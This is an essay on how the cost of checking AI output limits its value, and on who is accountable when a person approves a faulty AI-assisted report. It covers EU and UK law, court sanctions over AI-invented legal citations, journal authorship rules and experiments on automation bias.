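In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check AI output will limit how much the economy gains from AI. The cost of producing work with AI keeps falling as computing improves, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to appear. AI agents will therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The argument fits the early AI products that became popular, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can often judge in seconds.

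Catalini and colleagues argue that competition makes this worse, because a firm that skips checking keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm. Good checkers may also become scarcer, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people become experts. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both may miss the same errors.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that checking will remain time-consuming. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". Human reading speed may be fixed, but citations reduce how much a person has to read, and Lean spared mathematicians from reading 17 million lines.

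Even in mathematics, people still need to check some things, and they don't always do it. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its long proof. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. When the Xena post was written, its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are among the hardest parts.

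Checking time also doesn't have to grow with output if a manager only needs a bound on the error rate, because the number of items to sample hardly depends on the size of the batch. But if each client wants somebody to have read her report, every report still has to be read.

Better AI could also make checking unnecessary for some work. Lijo calculates that if a missed error wastes ten hours, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.85%. AI may already be good enough to go unchecked on low-stakes work. The argument of Catalini and colleagues is stronger for high-stakes work. If a missed error wastes 1,000 hours, the threshold is about 0.008%, and an organisation would need around 36,000 error-free reports to show that its AI had reached it.

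The warning about AI checkers is partly right. Models miss some of the same errors, but Song's mixed pair found many that two same-model reviews missed. A second AI can therefore help, though its approval isn't proof. The rest of the argument is mostly theory. Catalini and colleagues don't measure how fast the gap between production and checking is growing, and they themselves expect that AI could train new experts faster through simulated practice.

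They recommend investing in people who can check, in tools that make AI's actions easier to inspect, and in rules that make firms liable for the harm their systems cause. If liability made the agency bear all 600 minutes of a 600-minute error instead of 60, checking would become worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85% instead of 10%.

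## Who answers for an error that a person approved?

If an agency has to pay for its mistakes, it has a reason to check more reports. It also has a reason to blame an employee, and the person who approved the faulty report is the obvious choice. But that person may not be able to explain the report, and may not have been able to correct it.

### Liability, explanation and control

Suppose report 617 overstates a client's income and she loses part of her benefit. To get compensation, she needs to know who is liable, meaning whom the law can make pay. To learn how the wrong figure got there, she needs someone who can explain the work. To protect the next client, she needs whoever had the power to prevent the error. These may be three different people. The agency's director may be liable for a report they never saw, an engineer may be able to trace the error in the logs, and a manager may have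 chosen the faulty data source.

The batch of 1,000 reports, 50 of them with a serious error, shows how much these can differ. Ten of the errors concern facts missing from the clients' files. Suppose another 20 come from an expired table of benefit rates that the supervisor let the AI use. The sampler reads 100 reports and the verifier reads all 1,000, and each catches 70% of the errors in what they read. The co-authors, caseworkers who visited their clients and had the files, catch 24 of the 50 errors, as in the earlier example.

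| | Original errors left | Of these, errors the person could have prevented | What the person can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 46.5 | 0.5 | How they drew the sample, and what they found in 100 reports |
| Verifier | 15 | 5 | What they compared each report with |
| Supervisor | 50 | 20 | Which sources the AI used and which tests it passed |
| Co-authors | 26 | 26 | What they saw and heard, and why they recommended what they did |

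The sample contains five errors on average, one of which can't be seen in the file. The sampler catches 3.5, so a more careful reading would have caught only half an error more. If the agency prints the sampler's name on the whole batch, that person appears to answer for 46.5 errors. The verifier leaves 15, but ten of those couldn't be seen in the files. The verifier is also responsible for any errors they introduced, which the table leaves out. The co-authors leave more errors than the verifier and have less excuse, because they had both the file and the client in front of them.

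The client can usually bring a legal claim against the agency, whichever kind of human involvement it chose, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the company that supplies such a system to enable the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

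Of these, only automation bias concerns the overseer's own thinking, and the duty is just to help people "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the agency using the system decides whether a reviewer gets 72 seconds or ten minutes per item.

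The strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even this provision sets no minimum share of false matches that the two people must catch.

None of Article 14 applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits agency that buys a system today may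 therefore have more than three years before it must comply.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

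An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor credit score, and another company then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

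The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain it. SCHUFA could have explained the score but denied making the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

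By analogy, an AI's recommendation of ten hours of home care could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always adopt it. The analogy may not hold, because the case involved two companies and a numerical score. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do, but it sets no maximum error rate.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

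The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took full effect on February 5, 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers can further define "meaningful" by regulation.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one of its examples, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. A manager trained to review everyone studies the green applicants but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. It also says that helping to design the scoring system isn't enough, because this happens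 long before any decision about a particular person.

If each of the 1,000 reports determines a client's benefit, then by the same reasoning a sampler is meaningfully involved in at most 100 of those decisions, and a supervisor in none. A verifier who seriously considers each report is meaningfully involved in all 1,000, and so is a co-author who chooses the recommendation in each.

A decision that fails the British test is usually still lawful, but the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which many home-care reports contain. Organisations often don't realise they are failing the test. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them had told the ICO that their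 software only supported decisions.

A verifier with the time and authority to change every report could meet the British test while catching only 30% of the errors. A supervisor who cut the error rate from 5% to 1% by choosing the sources would fail it. The EU rules don't set a detection rate either. All three laws concern what a person is able to do, so an organisation that complies with them still has to measure how many errors its people find.

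### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have a more demanding duty, because a lawyer who signs a court filing answers for what is in it. Since 2023, judges have repeatedly applied this duty to filings that cite cases an AI invented.

In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two such matters in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against his local council. She denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was inexperienced and there were doubts about her supervision, but they referred her to her regulator. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay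 £2,000 each.

The other matter was an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 didn't exist. The client, who had done the research himself with AI, apologised and accepted responsibility. The judges still held his solicitor responsible and found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research. They referred the solicitor to his regulator too.

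Under the judgment, lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even if someone else used the AI, just as they would check a trainee's work. The duty also extends to supervisors. The judges told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had.

This strict rule is fair because lawyers can meet it. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, and at two minutes each, checking 45 citations takes an hour and a half. Checking what a real case decided takes longer. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. A Florida court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*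 (2026) requires lawyers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers both invented cases and inaccurate accounts of real ones.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions in which a party relied on invented AI content. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill, 2026). The database grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025, and by about five a day after that. In Britain, a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

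These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI. They also miss every invented case that no judge noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more closely.

### Who paid

In the case Brinsa describes, the lawyer led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but didn't penalise the firm, which had written rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. This division seems reasonable, because he knew the risk and could have opened the cases.

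A Delaware judge seems to have considered how much control each lawyer had over a brief that cited invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke professional rules, and that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors but paid nothing.

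Penalties can be much larger. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay that amount to the professional regulator, and that an expert called it the highest such figure in Canada. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Ending a case also punishes the client, who usually cannot check a citation.

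### Why journals don't accept an AI as an author

Scientific journals also hold human authors responsible for everything they submit, including what an AI wrote. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has stated since 2023 that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

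The committee requires authors to agree to make sure that questions about any part of a paper are properly investigated and resolved. This is mainly a duty to explain, and the committee doesn't expect authors to guarantee that the paper has no errors. Human co-authors can divide the duty, because a statistician can answer for the statistics. If an AI wrote the statistics section, nobody can answer for it unless one of the people understands it well enough. The invented references in conference papers show that authors don't always meet this standard.

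### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled an AI

In law and publishing, the person who signs can usually check the disputed statement, but radiologists often have to make a judgment that may turn out wrong however carefully they look. Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame for such errors in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. They had 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the information about the AI varied.

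| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had been right. Learning how often the AI raised false alarms eliminated this effect in the brain-bleed case but made no significant difference in the cancer case. Participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

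The experiment still suggests that liability could make the human check less independent. In the London screening study, panels overruled the AI on 2,400 women and were right about 2,307 of them. Only the other 93 could have sued over a missed cancer, so a jury would never see the decisions that spared women unnecessary tests. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they look wrong, and may feel safer missing a cancer if the AI missed it too.

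### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people are often blamed for an automated system's failure when they had little control over it. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. EDPS quotes her point that people do badly when they must take over at the last minute in an emergency.

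A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a clearer example, though the safety driver was partly at fault. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. American investigators found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers adequately. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Although she could have prevented that death, Uber could have prevented the wider problem by not relying on one person to stay alert in a car that almost never needed her to intervene.

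Some operators have even less control. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff could formally override it, but EDPS reports that they were overworked and poorly trained, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If one of these managers later blamed an adviser for approving a wrong classification, the adviser would be a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

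Senior people sometimes take more of the blame than the employee closest to the error. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff under pressure to meet targets issued many notices without proper review. A royal commission criticized ministers and senior officials most harshly in its 2023 report.

Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame people for errors they couldn't have prevented, but someone should still sign. If nobody's name is on a report, each person involved can assume that somebody else checked it. A named signatory has a reason to check it and to complain when there isn't enough time. This argument for signatures works only if the signatory can refuse to sign. A reviewer who must approve 400 items a day and can't refuse takes on the risk of blame with no way to reduce it.

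### Does accountability make people better at finding errors?

A few experiments suggest that accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other things didn't have this benefit. One of these was speed, which Cigna's scorecards for its medical directors reportedly measured.

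Results for professionals are less encouraging. In a 1998 study of airline pilots in a simulator, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability helps explain the mixed results. People think more carefully about a decision if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what that person wants, they tend to give that answer. If they learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they did. EDPS describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals that fits this pattern, because they tended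 to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

An agency could use these findings without threatening lawsuits. In the earlier example, a reviewer who signed 400 items unread could expect about one complaint. If a colleague also picked 5% of the approvals at random and asked the reviewer to show what evidence they had used, the reviewer would face about 20 questions they couldn't answer. A reviewer who had read the files could answer them, even about a report that later proved wrong.

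There is little evidence from everyday work. Courts have fined lawyers over invented citations since 2023, and the number of cases has kept rising. This doesn't prove that the fines failed, because far more people now use AI to write filings, and many of them represent themselves and have no professional licence to lose.

### What record would show that a review took place?

A signature and a date show that somebody approved a report. In a discussion on a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) asks what a hospital could prove six months after a doctor overruled an AI. Many organisations can show that the override happened, but far fewer can show what was on the screen, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether the doctor could still change the outcome. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that nobody can reconstruct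 some of these facts later, so the system has to save them at the time.

A useful record for report 617 might contain the AI's original draft, the model version, the time the caseworker opened the file, and the pages they looked at. It might show that they wrote down 20 hours of care before seeing the draft's figure of ten, changed the draft's figure, and gave two falls in March as the reason. It should also show that the report hadn't yet gone out and that the caseworker had the authority to change it without asking a manager. The record matters even more if the caseworker left the draft unchanged, because there is no correction to show that they looked. A short note of which pay slip supports the income figure would be better evidence than a ticked box.

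People can fake parts of such a record, or fill it in without thinking, as Bainbridge observed about operators' logs. The agency can make this harder by having the system record which pages the caseworker opened and by comparing a few of the notes with the file. Even an honest record shows only that a review took place, so the agency still needs planted errors or a blind re-examination to learn how many errors the reviewer catches.

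A detailed record may also embarrass the organisation that keeps it. The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim became public because Cigna's own documents contained it, so some organisations may prefer to store only the signature. That choice is risky under the GDPR, which requires the organisation to demonstrate that it complied. A detailed record also protects the reviewer. If it shows that the agency gave them 72 seconds and no access to the client's file, it will be harder to blame them for an error they had no chance of finding.
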